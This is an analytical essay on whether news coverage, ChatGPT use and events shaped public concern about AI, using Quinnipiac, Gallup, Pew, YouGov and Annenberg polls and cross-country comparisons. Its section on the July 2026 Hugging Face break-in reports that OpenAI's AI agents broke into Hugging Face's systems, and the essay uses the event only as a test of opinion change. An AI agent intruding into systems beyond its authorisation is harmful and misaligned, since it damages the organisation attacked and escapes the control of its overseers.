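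People's own use of ChatGPT cannot by itself explain the 14-point rise in the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI. By 2023, 18% of adults had used it. If they began with the same views as everyone else, 38% of them were already more concerned than excited, and the national figure would have risen only about 11 points even if all the others had become so. Frequent users also tend to be less worried than other people, so most of the rise probably came from people who knew chatbots only second hand. Concern rose 16 points among people aged 65 and over, who use AI least, and 13 points among adults under 30.

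People who know about AI second-hand learn about it from conversations, social media and employers as well as from journalists. Nervousness about AI products jumped in Ipsos's international surveys at about the same time as opinion shifted in the United States, which makes a purely American cause unlikely. But this does not separate the effects of ChatGPT, the coverage and the warnings, because all three reached many countries.

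### The Hugging Face break-in

The effect of a sudden event should be easier to date. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Doglu, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Two of the year's main probability surveys came too early to measure the public's reaction. On 18 August, a month after the disclosure, Pew Research Center reported that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, but it had finished interviewing on 28 June. Annenberg interviewed half of its summer sample in June and the rest between 7 and 19 July. Only the last four days followed the disclosure, and none followed OpenAI's admission. If people answered at an even rate during the July interviews, about 200 answered in those four days. Comparing them with the roughly 1,100 who answered earlier would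 reliably detect only a change of at least about nine points.

The next table compares answers to questions that pollsters repeated. Only the pairs marked "yes" have the break-in between them.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Break-in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 | No |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | +8 | No |
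| Annenberg: AI will have a negative impact on the US | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) | −2.4 | Barely |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 | Yes |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | +19 | Yes |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | −1 | Yes |

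The rises that Quinnipiac and Gallup (2026) measured came before the break-in, so it cannot have caused them. Quinnipiac's next two surveys give the best test, because they were only six months apart and both offered the same choice between harm and good. The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the difference is 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three.

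If the earlier rise of about one point a month had continued, 61% would have expected more harm than good by September. Opinion after the break-in was less negative than this simple projection. But part of the earlier rise came from undecided people making up their minds, which could not continue indefinitely.

Meanwhile, CARMA recorded an eight-point rise in the share of stories presenting AI as a risk or harm. Its figures cover 44 countries, so American coverage may have changed by more or less.

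Several things could explain why Quinnipiac's result did not follow the coverage. Many people may not have heard about the break-in, as most participants in Engagious's August message tests had not. Those who had heard may have seen little connection to their own daily lives, which the question asks about. A question about catastrophe or AI's effect on the country might have shown a larger change. Jacob Coxon's resignation post and the midterm campaign also fell between the two surveys and could have hidden an effect.

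YouGov described concern as rising quickly in September, which seems to contradict Quinnipiac. But negative expectations were already growing before the break-in, according to the headline of an earlier YouGov article. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the figures in the last two rows of the table. Far too much happened in the three years between those surveys to attribute the 19-point rise to any one event.

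News of the break-in was available to both liberals and conservatives. If such events moved opinion by themselves, conservatives should have become more concerned, as liberals did. Politics more likely explains the difference. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. In Pew's surveys, concern among Democrats had already risen five points in the year to June 2026, while concern among Republicans hardly changed.

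Comparing different pollsters' results would be misleading. A smaller share of people said AI was developing too fast in the September AP-NORC poll that Labow reported than in YouGov's May poll. The difference probably comes from the pollsters' different panels, since the break-in is unlikely to have made Americans more relaxed about the speed of AI.

Opinion can still change quickly on a narrower subject. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%. People were apparently not hearing more about AI in general, so if news caused the rise in opposition, it was probably news about data centres or electricity bills.

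### Coverage and opinion in different countries

Piper and Pearman found that stories about AI in the North American newspapers they compared were more than twice as likely to be negative as those in newspapers from India, China and the Middle East. Public opinion seems to differ in a similar way. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States.

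National averages of news tone and public opinion can match even if reading the news has no effect. Suppose half the people in one country and a fifth in another are worried about AI, and in each country readers and non-readers are equally worried. If the first country's newspapers happen to be more negative, tone and opinion will match perfectly, although the coverage has influenced no reader. With only four regions, a match could also be chance, since the most negative press would turn up in the most worried region one time in four even if tone and opinion were unrelated.

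Most people in those regions don't read the newspapers in the study, which all publish in English. China Daily has few readers among the Chinese public, so its positive stories can hardly explain why people in China are hopeful. Few Indians told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, so many must have given their opinions after seeing little coverage. Australia is a clear exception to the pattern, because its coverage was mostly positive in 2025 but its people are unusually pessimistic.

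Chile is more informative, because coverage and opinion there both seem to have become more favourable. Bucchi and colleagues found more optimistic reporting from 2023, and they cite national surveys in which a growing share of Chileans saw AI as an opportunity rather than a threat. Comparing a country with itself over time controls for fixed traits such as language, but not for other things that changed in Chile during those years.

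AI use spread through daily life in Chile, and the government was promoting the technology. It adopted a national AI policy in 2021, created a national AI centre, and paid for doctoral scholarships and 5G networks. In 2024 Chile ranked first in an index of AI development in Latin America. All this could have made reporters and the public more hopeful at the same time. Reporters may have written more about AI use at universities and organizations because it had become more common there.

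Bucchi and colleagues conclude that the press "actively structured the debate", but they studied articles rather than readers, and their results are about as consistent with the press reflecting opinion as with the press shaping it. Only about 450 of their 1,466 articles date from before 2023, and some of the archives they searched go back to 2000, so the earlier articles are a weak baseline and do not show the mood just before ChatGPT. Chilean opinion was also mixed, with widespread distrust of AI companies and worries about privacy and inequality.

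### Whether newsrooms follow their readers

The events of 2022 and 2023 give little support to the idea that editors shape AI coverage to suit an audience that is already worried. Public concern in December 2022 was about where it had been a year earlier, so the large increase in AI stories over the following months was not a response to rising alarm. Editors may have been responding to readers' curiosity about ChatGPT.

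The order of events in 2025 and 2026 fits the explanation better. Negative opinion rose in Quinnipiac's polls by March 2026 and in Gallup's by May, before CARMA's largest increase in stories about risk, between July and September. But CARMA had already recorded a smaller increase in the first half of the year, when opinion was also changing. The break-in also gave editors a reason to write about danger whatever their readers thought.

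If North American editors were catering to a particular fear of AI, their AI stories should be more negative than the rest of their news. Piper and Pearman's estimates, if sound, suggest the opposite, so the critical tone seems to be a general habit of these newspapers. Readers may have encouraged this habit, since bad news holds attention, but it would have affected AI coverage even if few people had feared AI. Years of negative coverage could still have made North Americans warier of new technology in general.

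Monthly polls and monthly counts of news coverage from the same country would show which usually changes first, but would not prove that one influences the other. An event like the break-in can change headlines within a day and opinion over several months, so coverage would change first even if it added nothing to the event's own effect on opinion.
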